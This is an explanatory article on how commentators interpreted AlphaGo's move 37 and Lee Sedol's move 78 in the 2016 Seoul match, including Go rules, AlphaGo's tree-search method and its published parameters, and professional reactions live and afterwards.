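# How commentators explained move 37 and move 78 of the 2016 AlphaGo–Lee Sedol match

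## What were the two moves, and who explained them to the public?

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth, the only game he won, became famous well outside the Go world. (Move numbers count both players' stones, so move 37 was AlphaGo's 19th stone and move 78 was Lee's 39th.) Professional players were explaining both moves to large audiences within minutes, without seeing any of the numbers AlphaGo had produced.

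### The game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19 × 19 grid. Banks (2016) describes the aim as getting the upper hand by surrounding the opponent's pieces, and says a player can usually choose from about 200 moves each turn. Stones do not move once placed. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as at least one empty point touches it along a line. When the opponent fills the last of those points, they capture the group and remove it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

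Players threaten captures more often than they make them, though, and territory decides most games. Under the Chinese rules used in Seoul, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround. White gets an extra 7.5 points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Players who think they are beaten usually resign before anyone counts, and all five games in Seoul ended in resignation.

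Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, where the side of the board forms part of the boundary. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft blog post from the days between games two and three, makes the same point about corners and sides, and notes that well over half of the board lies close to an edge. The outer three lines hold 192 of the 361 points. Stones further in do not enclose much at first but have influence, meaning that they will help in fights that have not started yet. Much of the skill in Go is judging how much influence is worth how much territory.

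Go players count lines from the edge of the board. A stone on the third line secures the territory below it fairly well, and a stone on the fourth line secures it less well but has more influence, so most opening moves go on one of these two lines. The fifth line is awkward because when Black presses a white fourth-line stone from above, White can often extend along the fourth line and take the territory below, which is usually worth more than the influence Black gains.

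Ko is a position where the two sides could take turns capturing a single stone forever. To stop this, the rules require a player to move elsewhere before retaking. So each side looks for a move that makes a threat too serious to ignore, and retakes after the other side answers it. Lee started a very large ko fight in game three and lost it.

### The match

Google DeepMind (2016) published the terms of the match in a press release on 22 February. Lee and AlphaGo would play five even games at the Four Seasons Hotel, with a million dollars for the winner. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, known as byo-yomi. A player in overtime loses a period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move, and loses the game when no periods remain. Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones.

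| Game | Date (2016) | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

Google stated during the match, in its running log *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), that all five games would be played whatever the score. Lee therefore played move 78 the day after he had lost the match. Some of the press, including Banks, called it a best-of-five match, but a best-of-five would have ended on 12 March with AlphaGo 3–0 up, before move 78 was played.

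Lee probably faced the same version of AlphaGo in both games, which matters for comparing the two moves. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the day of game two, one poster relayed a developer's remark from the broadcast that a single version would play the whole match.

### Where the stones went

Go players name a point by a letter for its column, from left to right, and a number for its row, from bottom to top. The letters run from A to T and skip I. P is therefore the 15th column, the fifth from the right-hand edge, and anyone who forgets the skipped letter will put a stone at P on the fourth line. *The move that taught a machine to dream*, a web page devoted to move 37, makes a larger error and puts the move at K10, the exact centre of the board. AlphaGo did play at K10 in game four, in reply to move 78.

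AlphaGo played Black in game two. Lee played move 36 at Q11, on the fourth line, about halfway up the right side. AlphaGo answered with move 37 at P10, and Lee replied at P11. The diagram shows the right side of the board after move 37, with B for Black, W for White and an asterisk for move 37. Column T is the edge.

```
    M N O P Q R S T
17  . . . . . . . .
16  . . B . B . . .
15  . . . . . B . .
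14  . . . . W W . .
13  . . . . . . . .
12  . . . . . . . .
11  . . . . W . . .
10  . . . * . . . .
 9  . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . W . .
 5  . . . . B W . .
 4  . B . B . W . .
 3  . . B W W . . .
 2  . . . . . . . .
```

Move 37 is a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a page of later computer analysis, calls it a fifth-line shoulder hit, while a poster in the forum thread called it a shoulder hit on a fourth-line stone. Both descriptions are correct because the black stone is on the fifth line and the white stone is on the fourth.

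Game four began with the same eleven moves as game two, again with Lee as White. By move 77, Black had a large sphere of influence in the middle of the board, and White's stones at the top and on the right were pressing on it from outside. Lee then played move 78 at L11, one diagonal step from the centre point. The move was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones to separate them, in this case the black stones at K11 and M11.

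```
    G H J K L M N O P Q R
17  . B . . . W W B . . .
16  . B W . . . B B . B .
15  W B . . . . B W . . .
14  B . . . . B W W . . .
13  B . . W . . B W . . .
12  W . . . . B B W . . .
11  . . . B * B W B W W W
10  . B . . . . W B B B W
 9  . . W . B . W . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . . . . .
```

The British Go Association's match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), places move 78 on the "11-11 point". This is the same point as L11, because the column labels skip the letter I, making L the 11th column.

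### The commentators

The explanations that English speakers remember come mostly from DeepMind's YouTube broadcast. Its analyst was Michael Redmond, the only Westerner to have reached 9 dan, the top professional rank. His co-host, Chris Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal* and a much weaker player, asked the questions a newcomer might have. The audience peaked at just under 100,000 in game one, by the British Go Association's count, and over 80,000 watched game two.

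The American Go Association ran a second English broadcast for stronger players, with Myungwan Kim, a Korean 9-dan professional who teaches in Los Angeles, and Andrew Jackson as host. In American Go E-Journal's *Google DeepMind Challenge Broadcast Update* (2016), Jackson said they wanted to explore variations in depth because DeepMind's stream had to serve everybody. Cho Hyeyeon, another 9-dan professional, took Kim's place for game three. One viewer remembered Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, joining Kim, probably in game four.

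This second broadcast started an hour after the first, which makes it harder to use as a record of live reactions. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Lee had about 95 of his 120 minutes left when move 37 appeared. If AlphaGo had used a similar amount of time, the move came a little under an hour into play, before Kim was due on air, so he may well have first seen it already on the board.

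Most people who watched the match did so in a language other than English. In Korea, where the game is called baduk, the cable channel Baduk TV carried every game, and the national broadcaster KBS dropped its normal schedule for the last one. DeepMind also arranged for four Korean professionals, Yoo Changhyuk, Kim Sungryong, Song Taegon and Lee Hyunwook, to take turns commentating. Of these four, Google quoted Yoo on game two and Song on game four. In China, Ke Jie and Gu Li, two of the world's strongest players, commentated on game one for internet broadcasters with an audience of about 60 million. Japanese professionals had their own streams.

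Little of this reached Western players directly. After the match, a forum user called daal asked other members in *Whad did you think of the Sedol-AlphaGo commentaries* which broadcasts they had liked. One member could judge Ke Jie's commentary only from short translations someone else had posted. Another had switched between Baduk TV and the two English streams, and found that Baduk TV showed the most variations and DeepMind's stream the fewest.

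An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan professional, and David Ormerod wrote commentary on the games for Go Game Guru, then the largest English-language Go website, whose daily visitors increased tenfold during the match. Some keen Western players combined several sources. For example, Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, reports in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that he followed Redmond during game two and Kim the next morning, along with Go Game Guru.

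Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 in October 2015 and was close to the DeepMind team in Seoul. In September 2016 DeepMind published his commentaries on all five games, with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both 9-dan professionals. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, pointed out that they included AlphaGo's assessments from during the games, which the broadcasts had lacked. Fan is thus the best-informed of the human commentators and the one with the closest ties to the company.

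Lee also spoke at press conferences after the games. Reporters could therefore ask him what he had been thinking when he played move 78, but they could ask only the people who had built AlphaGo about move 37.

### What the commentators could not see

While AlphaGo played, it kept an estimate of its own chance of winning, which DeepMind's staff could read but the broadcasters could not. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched game one from the VIP room with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. Chouard (2016) recounts in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* that about three hours in, Hassabis began passing his phone round to Google executives, and he could tell from their smiles that they thought they were winning. Their certainty came from a technical team studying AlphaGo's evaluation in another room.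 Silver had already whispered to Chouard that things looked good. The commentators could not tell who was ahead. Near the end, Redmond said that the game was still very close, and Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned soon afterwards.

Much the same happened in game two. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured it from about the midway point, when the professionals could not say who led. The British Go Association also recorded him admitting that his team had been less confident towards the end than the estimate implied, because the commentators kept changing their minds. The team could see the estimate, but was partly relying on commentators who could not. It was probably right to be cautious, since the match was meant to test AlphaGo's judgement and a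 high estimate could have been wrong.

Some viewers saw right away that it was hard to judge AlphaGo's moves without seeing its evaluations. An had called its move 80 in game one "slack". In *Four More Games*, Kierulf wondered whether he could trust that verdict, because the program might have already calculated that it was winning and just been removing risk. He wanted to see its evaluation of the move but couldn't.

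The commentators received some of the data, but late and second-hand. On 11 March, the rest day after game two, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that a programmer had searched the files and found a figure for move 37. He shared the figure but said he still did not really understand the mechanics. After game four, Hassabis and Silver went over the game with him in person.

Game five gives an idea of what fuller access to AlphaGo's data could change. Early on, AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die in the lower right, and Redmond said that day that it seemed to have made a mistake. Fan (2016), in *Game 5*, later went through the data and found that AlphaGo's win rate had barely moved, though he wrote that the choice was still foolish by human standards. The nearly unchanged estimate cannot show that the sequence was good, but it does rule out that AlphaGo had evaluated its position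 as disastrous at that point and was trying to recover. Nobody watching the broadcast could have ruled that out from the stones alone.

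## How did AlphaGo choose a move, and what numbers did it produce?

The win rate that DeepMind's staff watched during the games was only one of the numbers AlphaGo computed for each move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), published in *Nature* six weeks before the match, describes the method and gives the formulas and constants for the version that had beaten Fan Hui. By the paper's figures, a game lasts about 150 moves, and each turn offers so many choices that no computer can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo therefore spent most of its search on moves that looked likely, and it estimated who was winning in unfinished games that were far from over.

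### What DeepMind trained

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan there. These are amateur grades, so a 9 dan on KGS need not be a professional. Training adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the moves these players had made. The most accurate version ranked the human's move first in 57% of positions it had not trained on. The version that played Fan Hui did so in only 55.4%, but it was more than ten times faster, and speed mattered more. When DeepMind put the 57% network into the search instead, the program won 5% of its games against the version with the faster network.

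DeepMind then copied the policy network and improved the copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Without any search, the improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

DeepMind had the improved copy play over 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who had won. It used a single position per game because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result. In an earlier attempt with complete human games, the network memorised results for this reason, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The value network's output runs from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. Adding one and halving turns it into a win rate, so 0 means 50% and 0.2 means 60%.

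For rollouts, AlphaGo also had a much cruder move predictor that looked only at small patterns of stones. It matched the human move 24.2% of the time but took only two millionths of a second per move, compared with about three thousandths of a second for the policy network.

### One decision, step by step

AlphaGo's search built a tree with the position on the board as its root and possible continuations as branches. For every move in the tree, it stored a prior P, a visit count N and an average result Q. It then ran many simulations, each of which travelled down the tree and updated these figures.

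A simulation starts at the root. At each position it follows the move with the highest score:

```
score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)
```

The total is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant, which was 5 in the Fan Hui match. The exploration bonus, which is everything after the plus sign, is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search follows the policy network at first and the results later. The same rule selects moves for both players, with Q calculated from the perspective of the player to move. So when AlphaGo searched Lee's possible replies, it also started with those its policy network rated likely.

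Sooner or later the simulation reaches the edge of the stored tree, a position known as a leaf. AlphaGo added the position after a move to the tree only once the move had enough visits. The threshold was 40 against Fan Hui, though the program adjusted it to keep pace with its hardware. At that point the policy network gave every legal move in the new position a prior. (A pattern-based predictor supplied temporary priors while the policy network was still working.)

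AlphaGo evaluated the leaf in two ways. The value network gave its estimate v, and a rollout played the game to the end with the crude predictor choosing for both sides, which gave a result z of +1 or −1. The program combined them:

```
leaf evaluation = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z
```

Against Fan Hui, λ was 0.5, so the value network and the rollout had equal weight. If the value network's output was 0.2 and the rollout ended in a loss (−1), the evaluation was 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. A single rollout is very noisy, but the search averaged many of them. The version that used both the value network and rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one, so the two apparently made different mistakes.

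After each simulation, AlphaGo went back up the path, adding one visit to each move's count and updating its Q to the new average. In practice, AlphaGo kept separate averages for value outputs and rollouts and combined them afterwards, which gives the same kind of mixture and allows both parts to be inspected.

When time ran out, AlphaGo played the most visited move from the root. Visit count is more reliable than Q because a move with three visits can have a high average by luck, but it usually won't gather most of the visits unless its results hold up. If another move had the highest Q, AlphaGo searched for longer. It kept the part of the tree below the move it had played, continued searching during the opponent's turn, and resigned when its best Q fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% win rate.

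The prior affects which moves get visits early in the search, but it is not used in this final choice. A move with a tiny prior can still end up with the most visits if the search tries it and the results are good.

### Why the prior came from human moves

AlphaGo took its priors from the original policy network, although the self-play copy was clearly the stronger player. Silver and colleagues tried both in the search and found that the original worked better. They wrote that this was presumably because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training aims at the single best one.

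The selection rule makes this plausible. If a network puts 98% of its probability on one move, all the others share the remaining 2%, their bonuses stay small, and the search spends most of its time on the move the network already rated highest. If the probability is spread over five or six reasonable moves, the search has more influence on the choice. The paper reports no experiment that isolates this cause, so the explanation is a guess, although the result itself was measured. For the value network the result was the opposite, and the version trained on games played by the self-play copy did better.

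The prior was a prediction of human play. A low prior meant that strong players on KGS would rarely choose the move. It did not mean that AlphaGo had evaluated the move as bad, or even that it had evaluated the move at all. A professional's surprise at a move also roughly reflects human habit, so the two should usually agree.

### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, both in the games that trained its value network and in every rollout. A win by half a point therefore counted as much as a win by fifty, and AlphaGo maximised its estimated chance of winning rather than its margin.

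Human players count points, so a commentator sees a move that gives up two points for nothing as a mistake. But if AlphaGo's chance of winning stays the same, its objective doesn't penalize the move. *AlphaGo*, a web page that collects the program's games, includes an extreme example from May 2017, when a later version played a team of five Chinese professionals. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two. AlphaGo gave them far more than that because it was so far ahead that the points didn't affect the result.

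Kierulf's doubt about the "slack" move 80 in game one was therefore reasonable, but the same argument can be used to excuse any odd move. AlphaGo's objective rewards all wins equally, whatever the margin, and giving away points in a close game reduces the chance of winning. To explain an odd move as a leader playing safe, a commentator needs to know that AlphaGo's win rate was already high and that the alternatives would not have raised it.

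### What was different in Seoul

All the constants above are from the October 2015 version. Hours before game five, Müller said in *Mastering the Game of Go*, a lecture at the University of Alberta, that outsiders did not yet know what had changed in the five months since, apart from much more self-play.

DeepMind gave a fuller answer in October 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, and described the Seoul program for comparison under the name AlphaGo Lee. They called it similar in most regards to the version that beat Fan Hui, with these differences:

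- The value network learned from fast games that the whole program had played against itself, search included. The earlier one had learned from games by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated the process several times, so each new value network learned from a stronger player.
- Both networks were larger, with 12 layers of 256 planes each (the 2015 networks had 192), and trained for longer.
- The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and could evaluate more positions in the same time.

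In DeepMind's internal tournament, with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Lee rated 3,739 on the Elo scale and the version that beat Fan Hui rated 3,144. That gap corresponds to the stronger player winning about 97% of games. Professionals who prepared for the Seoul match by studying the Fan Hui games had therefore studied a much weaker player.

The constants probably changed too. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic method that tested settings in batches of 50 self-play games and used the results to pick the next settings. Two rounds of this tuning before the Lee match produced versions that won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against the untuned versions. The method tuned the exploration formula and the mixture of value network and rollouts, among other settings, and the best values were "very different" from those DeepMind had set by hand.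 The paper does not list the new values. So c = 5 and λ = 0.5 are published figures for October 2015, and nobody outside DeepMind can say how close they are to the figures used in Seoul.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed λ with one that depended on the move number. This gave the value network more weight in the opening and rollouts more weight in the endgame, with the two roughly equal around move 150. They do not say whether this change was in place by March 2016. If it was, AlphaGo's evaluation relied more on the value network at move 37, and to a lesser extent at move 78, than it would have under the 2015 formula.

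The time settings are better documented, because the team tuned them for Lee's match. AlphaGo spent the most time per move around move 150. With that schedule, it won 66.5% of games against a version that took a fixed 30 seconds per move.

The Seoul policy network probably still learned only from human games, since the 2017 paper mentions no change to its training data. However, Chen and colleagues write that DeepMind used fast self-play games to make training data for "the policy and value networks", without saying which version this began with. Without that detail, it is harder to read a Seoul prior as a prediction of human play.

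### What a prior of 1 in 10,000 does

DeepMind reported a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for move 37. Under the selection rule, a prior that low makes a move less likely to be explored. With c = 5 and P = 0.0001, the exploration bonus of an unvisited move is 0.0005 times the square root of the total visits to the position.

| Visits to the position | Exploration bonus | The same bonus in win-rate terms |
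|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 25 percentage points |

The visit counts are illustrative, since neither *Nature* paper gives the number for any move in Seoul. A million visits is plausible. According to the 2016 paper, each processor thread ran about 1,000 rollouts per second on an empty board, so 40 threads would need about 25 seconds to run a million if nothing else slowed them down.

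After 100 visits to the position, the improbable move's bonus is negligible, and almost any other move will have a higher score. After a million, the bonus outweighs even a large difference in Q, so the search will almost certainly have tried the move. This takes longer when the alternatives look better. Suppose the obvious move has a prior of 0.5 and has taken nearly all the visits so far, and an unvisited move starts with a Q of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. If the obvious move also has a Q of 0, the improbable move gets its first visit after about 5,000 visits to the position. If the obvious move has a Q of 0.1, a win rate of 55%, it takes about 50,000. If the obvious move has a win rate of only 45%, it takes about 500.

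The first visit, though, gives a move only one value network output and one rollout, and the search does not look at separate replies until the move passes the expansion threshold. If the first results are poor, Q drops, the bonus halves because the move now has a visit, and the search may not return to it for a long time. The search can easily pass over a move at this stage if its merit only shows after several accurate follow-ups.

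Every simulation passes through the position on the board, but each position further down the tree gets only some of them. If a million simulations start at the root, a tenth of them take a particular first move, and a tenth of those take a particular second move, the resulting position has 10,000 visits. The same improbable move has a bonus of 0.05 there instead of 0.5. AlphaGo was therefore more likely to examine an improbable move of its own in the current position than an improbable move by its opponent further down the tree. Once the opponent had played such a move, its prior no longer mattered. The new position became the root and received the full search, but AlphaGo might have almost nothing stored about it from earlier searches.

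AlphaGo adjusted the policy network's raw probabilities with a "softmax temperature" before using them as P in the formula. The temperature was 0.67 in the Fan Hui match. The notation in the 2016 paper suggests that AlphaGo raised each probability to the power of 0.67 and rescaled the results to add up to one. This would flatten the distribution and could turn a raw 0.0001 into as much as 0.002, making the bonus twenty times larger. Under the more common definition, a temperature below 1 makes small probabilities smaller instead. Readers therefore can't tell how hard it was for the search to reach a move with a reported probability of 1 in 10,000 unless they know whether the figure is from before or after the adjustment.

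### What a log could hold

Silver and colleagues published the full set of numbers for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, in which AlphaGo played Black. This example is a good guide to the kinds of numbers DeepMind's staff could have looked up for any move in Seoul.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prior | The policy network's probability for the move, without any search |
| Value output | The value network's estimate for the position right after the move, also without search |
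| Value average | The mean of the value outputs for all positions the search reached through the move |
| Rollout average | The mean result of all rollouts that went through the move |
| Visits | The share of simulations that went through the move |
| Main line | The continuation with the most visits at each step |

Three of these entries estimate who is winning, and Q, which combines the two averages, is a fourth estimate. A newspaper could report any of the four as "AlphaGo's win rate". They can differ a good deal for the same move, particularly when the value network misjudges a position and the search corrects the error a few moves deeper. The search figures also change during a turn, so a win rate taken ten seconds in may not match one taken at the end. Even the prior is partly random, because AlphaGo rotated or mirrored the board at random before giving it to the network, and the network's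 output varied across the eight orientations.

The main line is probably the most useful entry for a commentator because it shows the moves that the search rated best for both sides, and a strong player can check them. In the printed example, Fan played a different reply from the one AlphaGo had predicted in its main line, but he preferred the predicted reply when he commented on the game afterwards.

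None of the entries explains a move in words. The policy network received the board as 48 grids of numbers, which recorded features such as the colour of each stone, how long ago it was played and how many empty points its group touched. The most advanced Go knowledge in the grids was whether a move would work in a ladder, a simple chase that ends in capture or escape. No grid or output represented influence or shoulder hits. The program also had no opening book in which someone could have looked up the idea behind a move.

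With a complete log, someone could establish that AlphaGo preferred one move to another because the positions it reached through the first had higher evaluations on average. They could also see how much higher, and after which replies. The log would not explain why the value network gave those positions higher evaluations. If a commentator says that a shoulder hit works because it builds influence towards the centre, the log can show whether the main line goes on to use that influence, but it contains no explanation from AlphaGo to compare with the commentator's.

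## How did professionals judge move 37, live and afterwards?

Most explanations of move 37 date from after the game, when everybody knew AlphaGo had won. The reactions from the first few minutes are rougher, but the result could not have influenced them.

### The first minutes

Lee had just claimed the right side with Q11 when AlphaGo's reply, move 37, appeared on the broadcast. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, whose writer was watching live, reports that Redmond took the move for a transmission error. Huang could have put the stone on the wrong point, or the broadcasters could have miscopied the board. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one poster joked about Huang realising in mid-game that he had misplaced a stone.

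Redmond said P7, three rows further down, would have been a more normal move. A stone there would support Black's group in the lower right, and Black could then think about R8, inside the area White hoped to enclose between R6 and Q11. He expected AlphaGo to strengthen its group first and contest the right side from below. Instead, AlphaGo left the group as it was and pressed Q11 from the centre.

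The *Stonefight* writer at first judged the move more harshly. He thought P10 looked like a beginner's move because White could answer at Q10 and firm up the whole right side. Club players know this as the standard objection to pressing a fourth-line stone from the fifth line.

Fan was at the hotel, and he also found the move odd at first. He told a reporter after the game that it took him about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. In the same conversation, he made his much-quoted remark that it was "not a human move" and repeatedly called it beautiful. He had spent the five months before the match advising DeepMind and playing against AlphaGo, so he was used to its style and had good reason to take a strange move seriously. He also had a stake in the program, and he already knew the result of the game when he described his reaction.

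According to a rumour, some Chinese professionals reacted less respectfully. On the day of the game, a poster in the forum thread had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move and rated it "4-5p level", the standard of a fourth or fifth dan professional. The poster asked whether this was the shoulder hit, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. The story is third-hand and may concern a different move. Even if it is accurate, the professionals were calling the move mediocre for a world-title match, which is milder than calling it a blunder.

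### Who said "I thought it was a mistake"?

Many retellings attribute this sentence to Redmond. The web page *Move 37*, which wrongly puts the stone on the centre point, presents it as live commentary, with his name and rank underneath. The blog DevPulse quotes him as saying it and then adding that the move is very surprising.

Garlock was almost certainly the commentator who said he had thought move 37 was a mistake. A reporter covering the match from the hotel wrote down the exchange that day. One of the English-language commentators, whom the reporter described as a very talented Go player, called the move very surprising. The other chuckled and said he had thought it was a mistake. The American Go Association's broadcast had probably not started yet, which leaves Redmond and Garlock, and the description fits Redmond. The reporter named neither man, so this is an inference, but it also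 explains the DevPulse version, which attributes both remarks to one person and reverses their order.

It matters who said the sentence because it is the main evidence that experts condemned the move. Coming from a 9-dan professional, it would be a judgement of the move's quality. But Garlock, who said it, is a 3-dan amateur, and he may have been wondering, as Redmond was, whether the stone had been misplaced and AlphaGo had really played there. Redmond called the move "surprising", which is little evidence of whether he thought it was good.

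Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, that professional commentators initially thought move 37 was a mistake. This is only loosely true of the English broadcast. The rumour about the Chinese professionals would fit his claim better, if it could be confirmed.

### Lee's absence and his long think

Lee left the room around this time. One commentator guessed on air that he had needed to wash his face to recover, and the press repeated the guess. It is plausible, but Lee had a habit of leaving the board. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the documentary about the match, includes a conversation from before game one about a terrace where Lee could be alone, since he liked to "stalk" (presumably a mishearing of "smoke") in difficult situations.

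Accounts differ slightly on how long Lee took to reply. The reporter at the hotel wrote that he spent nearly 15 minutes on the move after coming back to the table. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, going by the clock, says he used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before answering. Both can be right, because the clock kept running during his short absence from the room. DevPulse says Lee took a 15-minute break away from the board, which seems to confuse the whole delay with the absence.

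By any of these counts, Lee thought for a long time for that stage of the game. He had spent about 25 minutes on his first 18 moves, or roughly 1.4 minutes each, and this one took him more than ten times as long.

The time Lee spent shows that he found the position hard, not that he thought the move was strange or bad. Motherboard quotes him as saying at the press conference, about AlphaGo's play in general, that there had not been a moment when he thought its moves were unreasonable. He was being gracious in defeat and may have felt differently at the board, but this is the only verdict from that day by the player who had to answer the move.

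### Reasons on the board

In his commentary for Go Game Guru, An Younggil called move 37 "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", which describes the move as unusual but leaves open how good it was. He also praised Lee's reply, which most popular accounts leave out, as if Lee had no good answer.

White had two natural replies. Q10, the textbook reply, extends along the fourth line and takes the territory below. Lee chose P11, which pushes up into the centre and towards the white stones at Q14 and R14. The *Stonefight* writer thinks Lee felt he had to defend the north. The position supports this, because if White takes Q10, Black can play P11 next, leaving Q11 with a black wall beside it and Black's strong top-right corner above. Lee gave up some security on the right side to keep his stones from being shut in.

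White's loss on the right side became visible late in the game. According to the *Stonefight* account, Black forced White's boundary there back to the second line from S10 down to S7. A white boundary on the fourth line has three points behind it in each row, and one on the second line has a single point, so the difference over four rows is eight points. This is a rough measure, since White never had a finished wall on the fourth line there and many other moves came in between. The first objection to move 37 was that it would give White the right side, but White did not keep this stretch of it.

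Kierulf explained the shoulder hit by Black's earlier moves. Move 15 was a peep, a move that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart. It appears to be the black stone at Q5, which threatened to separate R4 from R6 until Lee connected at R5. Kierulf wrote that professionals usually save this peep for much later and never play it before extending along the bottom. AlphaGo played it early and without the extension, added move 29 later, and then made "the whole thing work" with move 37. He counted about ten points of black territory there in the end. Kierulf is not a professional, and parts of his explanation may come from other commentaries he had followed before posting.

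Kierulf did not explain why the peep and the shoulder hit belong together, but it is probably because the peep strengthens White. It makes White connect, so after R5 White's lower-right group had fewer weaknesses for Black to use in an invasion of the right side. If Black's chances inside that area were already poor, Black lost less by pressing White from outside and letting White have some of it. Redmond evidently thought Black still had chances inside, because he meant P7 partly to prepare R8. Playing out the invasion with and without the peep could settle this.

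Redmond's fullest explanation from the time of the match came the next day, in his recap for the American Go E-Journal, where he discussed move 37 as part of the whole opening. Black has to make up for komi, so it needs to play fast and pressure White. He had found AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui too orthodox and too simple for this. In game two he saw unconventional, "speed-oriented" moves from the start, while Lee took territory and let AlphaGo "dance around the board". In Go, speed means taking the next important point before tidying up the last one. P10 fits that description because Black played in a new area instead of supporting the lower-right group with P7. This accounts for the move's style, but Redmond does not explain in the recap why Black should choose P10 in particular.

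Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a Go school's retelling, gives a reason more specific to the exact point: the stone connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks. The diagram supports the first claim. P10 is five rows above the black stone at Q5 and five rows below the one at R15, halfway between Black's positions in the two right-hand corners. P7 would have helped the lower group more and the upper one hardly at all. The retelling doesn't identify the weak groups or the attacks, and it was written with years of hindsight.

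In an anniversary article, the Korean daily *Kyunghyang Shinmun* described the shoulder hit more conventionally, as a way to restrain the opponent's influence before it can grow. White's stone at Q11 had faced the centre, and after P10 it faced a black stone. So a commentator could justify the move as limiting White, linking up Black or gaining speed, or as all three. The first two explanations lead to different assessments of Lee's push at P11. If the main purpose was to limit White's influence, the push recovered a good part of it. If the purpose was to link the two corners, the push matters less, because the black stone is still halfway between them.

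Fan had said he had never seen a human play this move, and many people took that to mean that the idea behind it was foreign to human Go. One poster in the forum thread disagreed on the day, and thought Takemiya, a Japanese 9-dan professional, would approve of move 37. Takemiya had pressed opponents from the sixth line, giving them territory on the fourth, and had built large central positions from unusually high points. The example shows that a top professional had accepted the same trade of edge for centre long before AlphaGo, on terms even more generous to the opponent. It doesn't contradict Fan, because it concerns the principle and not this particular move.

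### The commentaries of 2016 and the review of 2020

Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang had months to prepare the commentaries that DeepMind published in September 2016. Garlock reported that the commentaries covered the five games against Lee and three that AlphaGo had played against itself. *AlphaGo*, the page that collects the program's games, dates the self-play games to 29 February, nine days before the match, and lists a record with Fan's comments for each game against Lee, including game two.

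The file on game five in DeepMind's *Challenge Match* illustrates the method. Fan judges an opening position using an argument from Nie Weiping, a veteran Chinese professional. Nie mentally removes four white stones and the four corresponding black stones, reasoning that this leaves the balance about the same. In the position that remains, Black's stones are obviously too close together. Fan then corrects for the small gain Black had made in the removed exchanges and concludes that White is still ahead. The argument doesn't depend on a computer, and a reader can check it on a board. Fan, who was in the room, also saw Lee take off his watch at move 29 with shaking hands.

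Elsewhere the commentaries cite AlphaGo's own assessments, and Garlock quotes a remark that its data clearly "prefers White" in one position. The three professionals therefore knew the result and AlphaGo's numbers when they wrote, and they were writing for the company that had built the program. Where they agree with AlphaGo, their judgement is weaker confirmation than a live one would have been, because they could have adjusted their view to the data without noticing.

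According to a forum rumour, Gu Li laughed at move 37 in March. Another poster predicted on the day of game two that Gu and the others might have to reconsider. Gu spent part of the same year studying AlphaGo's games. In a statement released with the commentaries, Fan wrote of AlphaGo that "we found its ideas both exciting and inspiring". He was describing its ideas in general, so the statement doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind about move 37.

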